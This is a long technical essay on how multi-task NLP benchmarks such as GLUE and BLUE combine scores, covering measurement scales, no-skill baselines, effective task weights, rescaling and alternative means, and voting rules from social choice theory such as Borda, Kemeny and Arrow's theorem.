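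BRIDGE publishes an interval around each total, which BLUE's table lacks. Wu and colleagues redrew the test items at random 1,000 times and recorded how much the overall score varied. When models got instructions but no worked examples, Gemini-2.5-Flash came first with 44.8 (95% interval 44.1 to 45.6), followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 44.2 (43.5 to 45.0) and GPT-4o with 44.2 (43.4 to 45.0). The intervals overlap, so first place is in doubt. Each interval is about 1.5 points wide and based on 138,472 test items, while BIOSSES alone contributes 1.7 points of uncertainty to BLUE's total.

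*BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark from September 2026, reports its three parts separately. The best models reached 90% accuracy on 359 multiple-choice questions, a similarity score of 0.72 on 218 literature-synthesis tasks, and 80% accuracy on 10 problems on interpreting experimental images. In an equal-weight average of the three parts, each of those 10 problems would be worth 3.3 points.

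## Whether F1, Pearson and accuracy points can be added

In BLUE's total, a system that loses two points of Pearson correlation on one dataset can make up for it by gaining two points of F1 on another. Such a total ranks systems sensibly only if a point is worth the same on every metric. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the arithmetic mean is still the default in prominent suites, although critics object that gains on different tasks may not be comparable.

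### Scales and the means they allow

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens divided measurements into four types of scale, according to how much the numbers can be changed without losing information. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) applied his scheme to information retrieval in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*. On a nominal scale, the numbers only name classes, such as countries. On an ordinal scale, they also give an order, and they can be changed in any way that keeps it. On an interval scale, the differences also carry information, so only the unit and the zero point can change, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, has a natural zero, so only the unit can change. By Stevens's rules, a median needs at least an ordinal scale, an arithmetic mean at least an interval scale, and a geometric or harmonic mean a ratio scale.

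These rules exist because a conclusion shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Ferrante and colleagues illustrate this with the official sweetness classes of sparkling wine. Each class's number is its maximum sugar content in grams per litre. Five bottles from one winery get 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, and five from another get 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50. The first winery has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring the numbers keeps the classes in the same order but gives the second winery the higher mean, 534.2 against 305.8. The first winery has the higher median either way.

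If all the scores lie on one interval scale, changing its unit or zero can't reverse a comparison of means. But a benchmark averages over several scales, and one could change each of them separately. Suppose systems A and B score $a_t$ and $b_t$ on task $t$, and someone re-expresses each of the $n$ tasks with its own unit $\alpha_t > 0$ and zero point $\beta_t$. The difference between the two means becomes

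$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\big[(\alpha_t a_t+\beta_t)-(\alpha_t b_t+\beta_t)\big]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,(a_t-b_t)$$

Subtracting one system's average score from another's cancels each metric's zero point but not its unit. If system A is better on some tasks and system B on others, which one ranks first depends on the units chosen for the metrics.

Rescaling correlations can change which of two GLUE baselines ranks higher, even though the systems' answers stay the same. Recomputed from the task scores, the single-task system with attention and ELMo leads GenSen by 0.4 points. CoLA's Matthews correlation runs from −100 to 100, twice the range of accuracy. Adding 100 and halving the result would put it on accuracy's range, with coin-tossing at 50, and GenSen would then lead by 1.1 points. Also rescaling STS-B's correlations this way would put the single-task system back in front by 0.3.

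### The dispute over search metrics

Researchers also disagree about whether the individual metrics are interval scales. Ferrante and colleagues hold that the possible values of an interval scale must be equally spaced. If a search engine returns $n$ documents for a query, $r$ of them relevant, and the collection holds $R$ relevant documents in all, then $F_1 = 2r/(n+R)$. For one query and a fixed $n$, the values are equally spaced, because each further relevant document adds $2/(n+R)$. The spacing differs between queries with different $R$. If the engine returns ten documents, one more relevant one adds 0.1 when $R$ is 10 but only 0.02 when $R$ is 90. Recall, which is $r/R$, has the same problem, and Ferrante and colleagues compare averaging it across queries to averaging the weights of bodies on planets with different gravity.

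Metrics that depend on a document's position in the list can have unequal steps between their values even for a single query. Reciprocal rank, for example, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. If system A finds that document at positions 1 and 4 for two queries, and system B finds it at position 2 both times, A has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.5) but B has the better mean position (2 against 2.5). Ferrante and colleagues make the steps equal by replacing each value of a metric with its rank among all the values the metric can take. On standard search collections, this changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly.

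Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, argues that a metric's values don't have to be equally spaced to be averaged. He imagines a university that pays its four grades of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The grades are ordinal and the steps between salaries are unequal, but the average salary is still meaningful because the university really pays those amounts. Similarly, if users would pay one cent for a results page with a relevant document in first place, half a cent if it is in second place and a third of a cent if it is in third, then reciprocal rank measures what the page is worth to them and can be averaged. Making the steps equal would imply that a drop from 99th to 100th place hurts a user as much as a drop from first to second. Moffat concludes that objections to a metric need evidence about users, and that uneven spacing isn't such evidence.

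Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr replied in *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022) that equal spacing is an axiom in the formal theory of interval scales. They added that "meaningful" in that theory describes a statement that stays true after a permissible change of scale, not a number that makes sense to its users. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) continued the argument with another defence of reciprocal rank. Moffat seems right that gaps between the attainable values don't rule out a mean, since people average salaries even if no one earns $925. But his argument depends on an outside quantity such as money, and he had to invent the market research that supplies it.

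Both positions imply that averaging F1 and Pearson scores requires an exchange rate between them. Ferrante and colleagues say that scores from different scales can't be mixed, just as length and mass can't. Moffat allows averages within one metric but says that averages from two metrics rest on different assumptions about value and "are not convertible". The GLUE and BLUE papers give no argument for an exchange rate of one to one. Estimating a hidden "ability" from the scores doesn't supply a natural unit either. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites the objection that any order-preserving transformation of such abilities gives an equally valid model.

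Ferrante and colleagues also quote a practical test from the search researcher Stephen Robertson, by which a conclusion is robust if it stays the same under different transformations of the metric. If the conclusion changes, the transformations measure different things, and one has to decide which matters.

### What a system scores without any skill

The metrics also differ in what they give a system that has learned nothing. Suppose a share $p$ of the items is positive and a system labels everything positive. Its recall is 1 and its precision is $p$, so

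$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Labeling every pair positive gives an F1 of 81 on MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are positive, and 54 on QQP, where 37% are.

F1 also varies with class balance for systems that perform better than chance. The next table shows this for a classifier that labels 80% of positive items and 80% of negative items correctly. Only the proportion of positive to negative items changes.

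| | 68% positive | 37% positive | 10% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Classifier's F1 | 84 | 75 | 44 |
| Classifier's Matthews correlation | 57 | 59 | 41 |
| F1 for always answering "positive" | 81 | 54 | 18 |
| Accuracy for always giving the more frequent answer | 68 | 63 | 90 |

An F1 of 84 is only 3 points above its no-skill score, while an F1 of 44 is 26 points above its own. Accuracy has the opposite defect when 10% of items are positive, because a system that labels every item negative scores ten points higher than the classifier.

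Two metrics can give very different scores to the same answers. *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* describes a competition to sort remarks by people seeking emotional support into nine classes, one of which holds about 52% of the remarks. One team reached an accuracy of 67.6 but a macro-F1 of 33.0. An organiser who included this task in a larger average would give the team about twice as many points for it by using accuracy instead of macro-F1.

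Pearson correlation has a no-skill score of 0, like Matthews, but it ignores errors of shift and scale. Replacing every prediction $x_i$ by $a + b x_i$ with $b > 0$ multiplies both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation by $b$, so $r$ stays the same. Suppose people rate five sentence pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that predicts 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 scores 100, although it is off by 1.12 on average, hardly better than the 1.2 from always answering 3. A system that predicts 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5 scores 94, although every prediction is off by only 0.5. By contrast, a classifier whose internal scores are all too high labels too many items positive and may lose accuracy.

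Like F1, Pearson depends on the mix of items. Suppose a system's predictions equal the human ratings plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the human ratings have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected correlation is about $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}$. On a 100-point scale, that is 83 when $\sigma$ is 1.5 and 60 when it is 0.75, even though the errors are the same size.

A system with no skill would average about 41 on GLUE. It would score 0 on CoLA and STS-B, 33.3 on the three-class MNLI, 50 on SST-2, QNLI and RTE, and 65.1 on WNLI. Always answering "positive" would give it task scores of 74.5 on MRPC and 45.5 on QQP. The average is an estimate because it assumes that the test sets have the class shares that Wang and colleagues give for each dataset, and they warn that QQP's test set has a different balance from its training set. On the same assumption, three of their six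 single-task baselines score slightly below the no-skill score on MRPC, and the one with attention and ELMo only matches it. Between that baseline's 74.5 on MRPC and its 35.0 on CoLA, only the lower score is evidence of skill.

### Which tasks decide the order

A high no-skill score doesn't by itself change a ranking. The order depends on the differences between systems, so the tasks on which they differ most have the most influence. If task $t$ has nominal weight $w_t$, its effective weight in a comparison of A and B is its share of the difference in overall score:

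$$e_t=\frac{w_t\,(a_t-b_t)}{\sum_u w_u\,(a_u-b_u)}$$

GLUE's simplest single-task baseline scores 63.9 (64.0 when recomputed), and adding ELMo raises it to 66.4. CoLA rises from 15.7 to 35.0, which adds 2.1 points to the overall score, out of a total gain of 2.4. CoLA's effective weight here is therefore 88%, although its nominal weight is 11%. Three tasks got worse, including QNLI, whose effective weight is −18%. Wang and colleagues noted that ELMo helped most on single-sentence tasks such as CoLA, but the overall score can't show this.

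For a whole field of systems, one can replace the difference with a covariance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, study indices such as university league tables and trace this definition to psychometric work by Stanley and Wang around 1970:

$$e_t=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_t s_t,\,S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the task score, $S$ is the overall score, and the task weights add up to 1. For the 17 baselines in the GLUE paper, the formula gives CoLA a weight of 41%, MNLI 18% and SST-2 11%. The other six tasks share the remaining 30%. RTE gets 4%, and WNLI gets 0 because every system has the same score on it. The weights differ mainly because scores are more spread out on some tasks than on others. The baselines range from 0 to 35 on CoLA but only from 50.1 to 59.2 on RTE.

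Correlation between tasks matters as well as spread. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If publications have seven times the variance of the other two and none of the scores are correlated, publications account for seven ninths of the variance of the average. If the dean instead equalises the variances, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, those two have effective weights of about 39% each and publications only 23%. Similar tasks in a benchmark can gain effective weight in the same way, in addition to the weight they get from being counted several times.

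Paruolo and colleagues object that effective weights can be negative, as QNLI's was, and that they capture only linear relationships. They prefer to measure how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one component were held fixed. Effective weights also change with the systems being compared. WNLI's was 0 among the 2018 baselines, but WNLI decided the later comparison with human crowdworkers.

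Unequal effective weights aren't always a fault. If systems differ greatly in one ability and hardly at all in the others, that ability should decide the order. But on CoLA, part of the spread comes from the choice of metric. Halving the differences between CoLA scores, as in the rescaling above, would reduce the task's influence even if every system's answers stayed the same.

### Four repairs and their hidden weights

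Benchmark designers often try to make task scores comparable before averaging them. Four common formulas are

$$\frac{s_t-c_t}{100-c_t}\qquad\quad \frac{s_t}{h_t}\qquad\quad \frac{s_t-\min_t}{\max_t-\min_t}\qquad\quad \frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The first formula subtracts the no-skill score $c_t$ and divides by the range that remains. The second divides by the human score $h_t$. Min-max scaling gives the best listed system 1 and the worst 0. The last formula, the z-score, measures how many standard deviations $\sigma_t$ a system is from the mean $\mu_t$ of the listed systems.

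All four rescalings have the form $\alpha_t s_t+\beta_t$. The $\beta_t$ term cancels when comparing two systems, so subtracting the no-skill score alone doesn't change their order. The division sets the weights by making a raw point on task $t$ count in proportion to $1/(100-c_t)$, $1/h_t$, $1/(\max_t-\min_t)$ or $1/\sigma_t$, depending on the rescaling.

The table shows how much a raw point on each of five GLUE tasks adds to the total under each formula, with a point on CoLA set to 1. The last two rows give the totals for the single-task system with attention and ELMo and for GenSen. All totals except the z-scores are multiplied by 100. The human scores come from Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers. The last two columns use all 17 baselines and leave out WNLI, because every system ties on it and both formulas would therefore divide by zero.

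| | Plain mean | No-skill | Human level | Min-max | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| STS-B | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| MNLI | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| RTE | 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| MRPC | 1 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Single-task system's total | 66.6 | 38.4 | 76.7 | 59.0 | 0.37 |
| GenSen's total | 66.2 | 39.3 | 74.9 | 68.2 | 0.65 |

The single-task system ranks above GenSen under the plain mean and human scaling, but below it under the other three rules. The best multi-task system, which started with a 3.5-point lead, stays first under all five. Only its first place is robust by Robertson's test.

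Scaling by human scores carries over any error in those scores. The crowdworkers averaged only 70 on QQP, whose labelling convention they hadn't learned, so the single-task system reaches 109% of "human level" there. Subtracting the no-skill score from both the system's score and the human score would make this worse. On MRPC, the no-skill and human scores are only nine points apart, so one MRPC point would count as much as seven CoLA points. Dividing by a baseline system's score has a similar problem when that score is small. *1GC-7RC* (2026) averages improvements relative to a baseline. On CoLA, the relative improvement would be undefined if the baseline were GLUE's simplest sentence encoder, which scored 0.

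Min-max scaling and z-scores depend on which systems are included. If a broken system that scores 0 on every task is added to the 17 baselines, the minimum on every task becomes 0. This widens the range from 9 points to 59 on RTE but leaves it at 35 on CoLA. Under min-max scaling, the single-task system then leads GenSen by 4.9 points instead of trailing it by 9.2. *TML-Bench* (2026) and *TabPFN-3* (2026) both scale by the best and worst of the models they evaluate. *TabArena* (2025) offers a variant that gives the median system 0 and raises negative values to 0, which limits the influence of very poor entries. But the best score can also change, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) warns that changing the set of candidates can change its reference scores.

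Paruolo and colleagues add that z-scores work badly when the scores are very skewed, and make results from different years hard to compare if the mean and variance have shifted. Min-max scaling equalises the ranges but not the variances, so the effective weights still differ, and no linear rescaling can equalise both.

### Geometric and harmonic means

Another proposal keeps the task scores and changes the mean. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recommend two alternatives, which they also used to re-rank GLUE:

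$$G=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}s_t\Big)^{1/n}\qquad\qquad H=\frac{n}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} 1/s_t}$$

Both have been used to measure the speed of computers. Shavrina and Malykh cite Fleming and Wallace, who in 1986 recommended the geometric mean $G$ for results expressed relative to a reference machine. Suppose computer A runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and computer B takes 20 seconds for each. Relative to A, B's times are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so B looks slower. Relative to B, A's times are 0.5 and 2, so A looks slower by the same amount. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Dividing every machine's time on each program by the reference machine's time divides all their geometric means by the same number, so the choice of reference can't change the order.

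The harmonic mean $H$ is meant for averaging rates, and Shavrina and Malykh cite a 1988 paper by James Smith for this use. A car that travels 100 kilometres at 50 km/h and another 100 kilometres at 100 km/h takes three hours. Its average speed is 66.7 km/h, the harmonic mean of 50 and 100, rather than their arithmetic mean of 75. The harmonic mean is right here because the two distances are equal and the total time is the sum of the two travel times.

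Multiplying one task's scores by any positive constant doesn't change the order of systems under the geometric mean, but the geometric mean still requires a true zero on every task. Ferrante and colleagues compare five temperatures in Paris with five in Rome and find that Paris has the higher geometric mean in Celsius and Rome in Fahrenheit. Task scores have the same ambiguity. An accuracy of 55 on a two-class task is 10% better than 50 if zero means no correct answers, but infinitely better if zero is set at the accuracy expected from guessing.

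The case for the harmonic mean is weaker. Shavrina and Malykh justify it by analogy with F1. But precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of true positives, so their harmonic mean is that number divided by the average of the two denominators. An accuracy on RTE and a correlation on CoLA have no common numerator, and they have no total that corresponds to the three hours of driving.

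The geometric and harmonic means both give more weight to low scores. A small gain on task $t$ raises the geometric mean in proportion to $1/s_t$ and the harmonic mean in proportion to $1/s_t^2$. GenSen scores 7.7 on CoLA and 59.2 on RTE, so a point on CoLA raises its geometric mean about as much as 8 points on RTE, and its harmonic mean about as much as 59. An organiser who wants to penalise systems that do poorly on any one task may welcome this, but in GLUE it would add to the influence of the task that already had the most.

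Even for speeds, which it is well suited to averaging, the harmonic mean can give a few low values most of the weight. The SWE-fficiency benchmark, which tests whether AI agents can make software run faster, combines the speedups on 498 tasks with a harmonic mean. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that a submission's ten worst tasks carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. When they limited the penalty for slow results, six of eight submissions changed rank.

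The geometric and harmonic means fail when scores are zero or negative. Two of GLUE's baselines scored 0.0 on CoLA, so their geometric mean is 0 whatever they score on the other eight tasks, and their harmonic mean requires dividing by zero. Correlations can also be negative. With nine tasks, one negative score makes the geometric mean negative, but two make it positive, so a system can raise its overall score by scoring below zero on a second task. With SuperGLUE's eight tasks, one negative score leaves the geometric mean with no real value. A system that scores 80 on eight tasks and −1 on a ninth has a harmonic mean of −10. Shavrina and Malykh acknowledge that some metrics take zero or negative values and leave the problem open.

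Adding a large enough constant would make every score positive, but the ranking could then depend on the constant chosen. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem because the constant raises every system's mean by the same amount.

### The case for the plain mean

The plain mean's exchange rate between metrics is no better justified than those of these alternatives, but the mean has practical advantages. Readers can recompute it by hand, which is enough to find the errors in BLUE's table. The difference between two means splits exactly into one contribution per task, so readers can see that most of ELMo's gain came from CoLA. Improving the score on any task also raises the mean if the other scores stay the same.

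Moffat's argument also gives some support to adding these scores. He discusses conference organisers who turn referees' verdicts, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", into numbers from −3 to +3 and average them. Different numbers might admit different papers, but he considers the average defensible if the organisers choose the numbers on principle and before they see the results. GLUE and BLUE meet the second condition, because their organisers fixed the metrics and weights in advance and nobody could tune them to favour a later entrant. But the organisers took most of the metrics from earlier work on each dataset, and never asked how many points of F1 a point of correlation should be worth.

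The strongest advantage of adding raw scores is stability. With equal weights and fixed metrics, the order of two systems depends only on their own scores, so submitting a third system can't reverse it. A total from 2018 also keeps its meaning in later years as long as the test data and metrics stay the same. Rescaling against fixed no-skill or human reference scores preserves this stability, while min-max scaling and z-scores lose it. Averaging each system's rank on every task, as *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) does to avoid adding up unlike metrics, also loses it.

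## What social choice theory says about combining task rankings

If nobody knows how to convert points of Pearson correlation into points of F1, an organiser can rank the systems on each task instead of adding their scores. Rescaling a metric doesn't change the ranking. The organiser then has to merge nine or ten rankings into one, which is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision.

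Social choice theory can be applied to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and systems as candidates. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) use this analogy to divide benchmarks into cardinal ones, which combine scores as GLUE and BLUE do, and ordinal ones, which combine only ranks. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) re-rank published leaderboards with voting rules. They call the principle behind the mean utilitarian, after the doctrine that adds up everyone's welfare.

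### Majority comparison and the Condorcet cycle

The simplest ordinal rule compares two systems at a time. System A beats system B if it scores higher on more tasks than B does. This works for two systems, but with three or more the results can contradict one another:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three systems are ranked on three tasks. A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Each task has a consistent ranking, but no system beats both of the others on a majority of tasks. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and it is now called a Condorcet cycle.

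*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for cycles in the published results of HELM, which records several metrics for each language model, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. It counted each metric as one vote and found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. On the formal logic exam, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity of output, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The search had many chances to find a cycle, because it tried every set of three metrics from a pool of six and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle.

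Even when some systems form a cycle, another system can still beat every other one head-to-head. Condorcet proposed that such a candidate, called a Condorcet winner, should win. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats tasks as voters and reports a Condorcet winner in both collections it covers: 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard's 24 reasoning tasks.

### The Borda count and the irrelevant system

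Jean-Charles de Borda, a member of the same French academy as Condorcet, proposed a points system in 1770. On each task the last of $L$ systems gets 0 points, the next one up gets 1, and so on up to $L-1$ for the first. If $r_{it}$ is the rank of system $i$ on task $t$, its Borda score over $n$ tasks is

$$b_i=\sum_{t=1}^{n}(L-r_{it})=nL-\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_{it}$$

Tied systems share the average of their ranks. The second form shows that one can add up each system's ranks and put the lowest sum first. Without ties, a system's points on a task equal the number of systems it beats there. Borda therefore gives the same order as the mean win rate, the average share of opponents a system beats. Some current leaderboards use one or the other.

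Ranking models by accuracy on a single task is equivalent to a Borda count with each question as a voter, provided every model answers each question once. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies voting rules to questions in this way. Each question splits the models into two groups, those that got it right and those that got it wrong. By the formula above, a right answer earns $L/2$ points more than a wrong one, regardless of the size of each group, so the Borda order matches the order by accuracy. The two rules can give different orders only when voters rank candidates on more than two levels, as tasks usually do.

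With more levels, the Borda order of two systems can depend on a third. Suppose A, B and C finish in that order on three tasks, and in the order B, C, A on two others. If each task gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If C is removed and each task gives 1 point to the winner, A beats B by 3 points to 2.

| | Three tasks | Two tasks | Borda points | Points without C |
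|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | last | 6 | 3 |
| B | second | first | 7 | 2 |
| C | last | second | 2 | – |

Borda ranks B first, although A beats both B and C by three tasks to two. If C withdraws, A wins by 3 points to 2. C is worse than B on all five tasks, yet including it puts B ahead of A, because it adds five points to B's score, one for each task, and only three to A's. Borda thus violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the order of two systems must not depend on which other systems are on the list.

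This also happens with real scores. Leaving aside WNLI, on which all systems tie, the single-task GLUE baseline with attention and ELMo beats GenSen on four tasks and loses to it on four. If they are the only entrants, Borda ranks them level. If the multi-task system with attention and ELMo is added, the single-task system leads GenSen by 7 points to 6, because it beats the multi-task system on three tasks and GenSen does so on only two.

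Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models on each MMLU subject, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity, and added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a model whose addition reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. On high school world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude-3-Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

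### The Kemeny consensus

John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the tasks. Let $d(\pi,\pi_t)$ be the number of pairs of systems that a proposed ranking $\pi$ and the ranking $\pi_t$ on task $t$ put in opposite orders. This number is the Kendall distance between the two rankings. The Kemeny consensus is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{n}d(\pi,\pi_t)$$

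An example from Zhang and Hardt shows how Kemeny's rule resolves a cycle. Of nine tasks, four rank three systems A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6 tasks to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Under Borda, A and B tie with 10 points each. Kemeny's rule chooses A, B, C because that ranking has the fewest disagreements with the tasks. It disagrees with three tasks about A and B, two about B and C, and five about A and C, for a total of 10, while the other five possible rankings have between 12 and 17. The chosen ranking overrides only the narrowest of the three majorities. When there is no cycle, Kemeny's rule follows the majorities, and in the five-task example it puts A first, whereas Borda puts B first.

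Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule with three properties. The first is neutrality, which means the rule treats all candidates alike. The second is consistency, which means that if two separate groups of voters produce the same ranking, the combined group must produce it too. In BLUE, if the clinical and biomedical datasets gave the same ranking, all ten datasets together would have to give it as well. The third is a Condorcet property, which means a candidate never ranks directly below one that it beats, so a Condorcet winner always comes first.

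The Borda count is neutral and consistent but can miss the Condorcet winner, as it did in the five-task example. Kemeny's rule is also neutral and has the Condorcet property, but it is consistent only for whole rankings. Young and Levenglick also proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for choosing just a winner can both be consistent and always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. So two halves of a benchmark can have the same Kemeny winner while the whole benchmark has a different one.

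Finding a Kemeny consensus is hard because the number of possible rankings grows very quickly with the number of systems. BLUE's six systems can be ranked in 720 ways, which a computer can check almost instantly, but twenty systems can be ranked in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They recommend Kemeny's rule in principle but use Borda instead in their tests on simulated and published scores. A Borda ranking is easy to compute and has at most five times the minimum number of disagreements.

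Kemeny's rule also depends on irrelevant systems, though less than Borda's does. In the nine-task example, it ranks A first and C last. If B withdraws, C beats A by five tasks to four, so their order reverses. But removing the system at the top or bottom of a Kemeny ranking can't reorder the rest, because a better order for the rest would have improved the full ranking too. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young shows that a slightly weaker form of independence is enough to characterise the method, which he traces back to Condorcet.

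### Arrow's theorem

Majority comparison can produce cycles, and the Borda and Kemeny rules depend on irrelevant systems. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in the early 1950s whether any rule avoids both faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists his conditions, which for a benchmark read as follows:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
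- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: a system that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task settles the overall order regardless of the others.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two systems depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Arrow proved that with at least three candidates and two voters, no rule that uses only rankings meets all five conditions. His version assumes a fixed list of candidates and lets only the votes vary. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for lists that can change, which suits a leaderboard that gains new entries.

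Three tasks are enough to show the conflict for a rule that treats all tasks alike and all systems alike. Under independence, the order of two systems can depend only on the vote between them, so the rule must handle every 2–1 vote in the same way. In the Condorcet cycle, ranking the majority's choice higher gives a circle, and ranking it lower gives the reverse circle, so the rule must treat every 2–1 vote as a tie. Suppose the three tasks rank the systems A, B, C; A, B, C; and B, C, A. A ties with both B and C, so B and C should also tie. But B beats C on every task, so the Pareto condition requires B to rank higher. Arrow's theorem shows that dropping equal treatment doesn't help, because a rule that meets the other four conditions has to follow a single task.

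Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean, because the mean uses more than rankings. Suppose A scores 80 and 60 on two tasks, and B scores 70 and 65. A has the higher mean, 70 against 67.5. If B's second score rises to 75, B has the higher mean, 72.5, although the order on each task is unchanged. A rule that used only the rankings would give the same result in both cases. The mean satisfies independence if that condition is restated in terms of scores. It also respects unanimity and never produces a cycle, and no single task always decides the overall order.

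The mean can do this only if scores on different tasks are comparable. Arrow left strength of preference out of his framework because "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to include strengths of preference and comparisons between people. Benchmark scores on different tasks aren't comparable just because they are all numbers, as the effect of rescaling CoLA on the GLUE ranking showed.

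Zhang and Hardt also warn that one task can dominate the mean if scales differ, which they regard as a breach of non-dictatorship. That description seems too strong for GLUE, because the multi-task system among the 2018 baselines leads the single-task system overall despite scoring lower on CoLA, which has by far the largest effective weight among those baselines.

### Rankings that fit together

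Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics and tasks don't produce every combination. A model that does well by one measure of accuracy usually does well by another. Gordienko and colleagues therefore drop this requirement, known as unrestricted domain, and ask which patterns of rankings guarantee a good result.

The method combines rankings in two steps. Within each dataset, one model ranks above another if it does better on a majority of the metrics. A second rule, called commonality sharing, then works like a median for the datasets' rankings and picks the most central one. This second step needs proper rankings as input, so the first must not produce cycles. Any one of three restrictions on the metrics' rankings ensures this.

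Rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be ordered, for instance by size, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With three models, this means that one of them is never last, which rules out a Condorcet cycle, where each model is last once. On MMLU's exam on human aging, the later of two GPT-4 versions ranks first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed, and the earlier GPT-4 on brevity. But the earlier GPT-4 is never last, and majority comparison puts it first, GPT-3.5 second and the later GPT-4 third.

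Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other. Which group ranks higher can differ between metrics. In any set of three models, there is therefore one that no metric ranks in the middle. This pattern can arise when some models are both less accurate and slower than the rest.

Rankings are *distance-restricted to degree 1* if any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models. All the rankings are then identical, except that two adjacent models may swap places.

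With an odd number of metrics, three or more, each restriction guarantees that majority comparison gives a ranking and meets Arrow's remaining conditions, including independence. The five-task example above fits this result if its tasks are treated as the voters. B is never last, so the rankings are single-peaked. Majority comparison gives the order A, B, C, and A stays ahead of B if C is removed. Borda still puts B first, even though the rankings meet the restriction.

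Gordienko and colleagues tested how often real results have these patterns. On MMLU, they paired 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 combinations. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one restriction held on all 57 subjects. The restrictions are sufficient but not necessary for majority comparison to give a consistent ranking. When each combination on each subject is counted as a separate case, majority comparison gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases. With random rankings of the same sizes, it would do so in 66.6%.

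These high figures depend on the choice of metrics and the number of models. Four of the six metrics are variants of the same accuracy measure that differ in how much extra text or formatting they allow, so they nearly always agree. Every case gave a consistent ranking when three of these variants were the voters, but only 80.8% did when the voters were one accuracy metric, speed and brevity. Most of the model sets were also small. For nine models and three metrics, the rate was 80.0%, compared with only 14.2% for random rankings.

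The next table compares three collections with three metrics each. PMLB and OpenML contain datasets for testing general machine-learning methods. The metrics are accuracy, speed and brevity for MMLU; accuracy and two kinds of robustness for PMLB; and accuracy, training time and test time for OpenML.

| | Cases | At least one restriction holds | Consistent majority ranking | One system beats all others |
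|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

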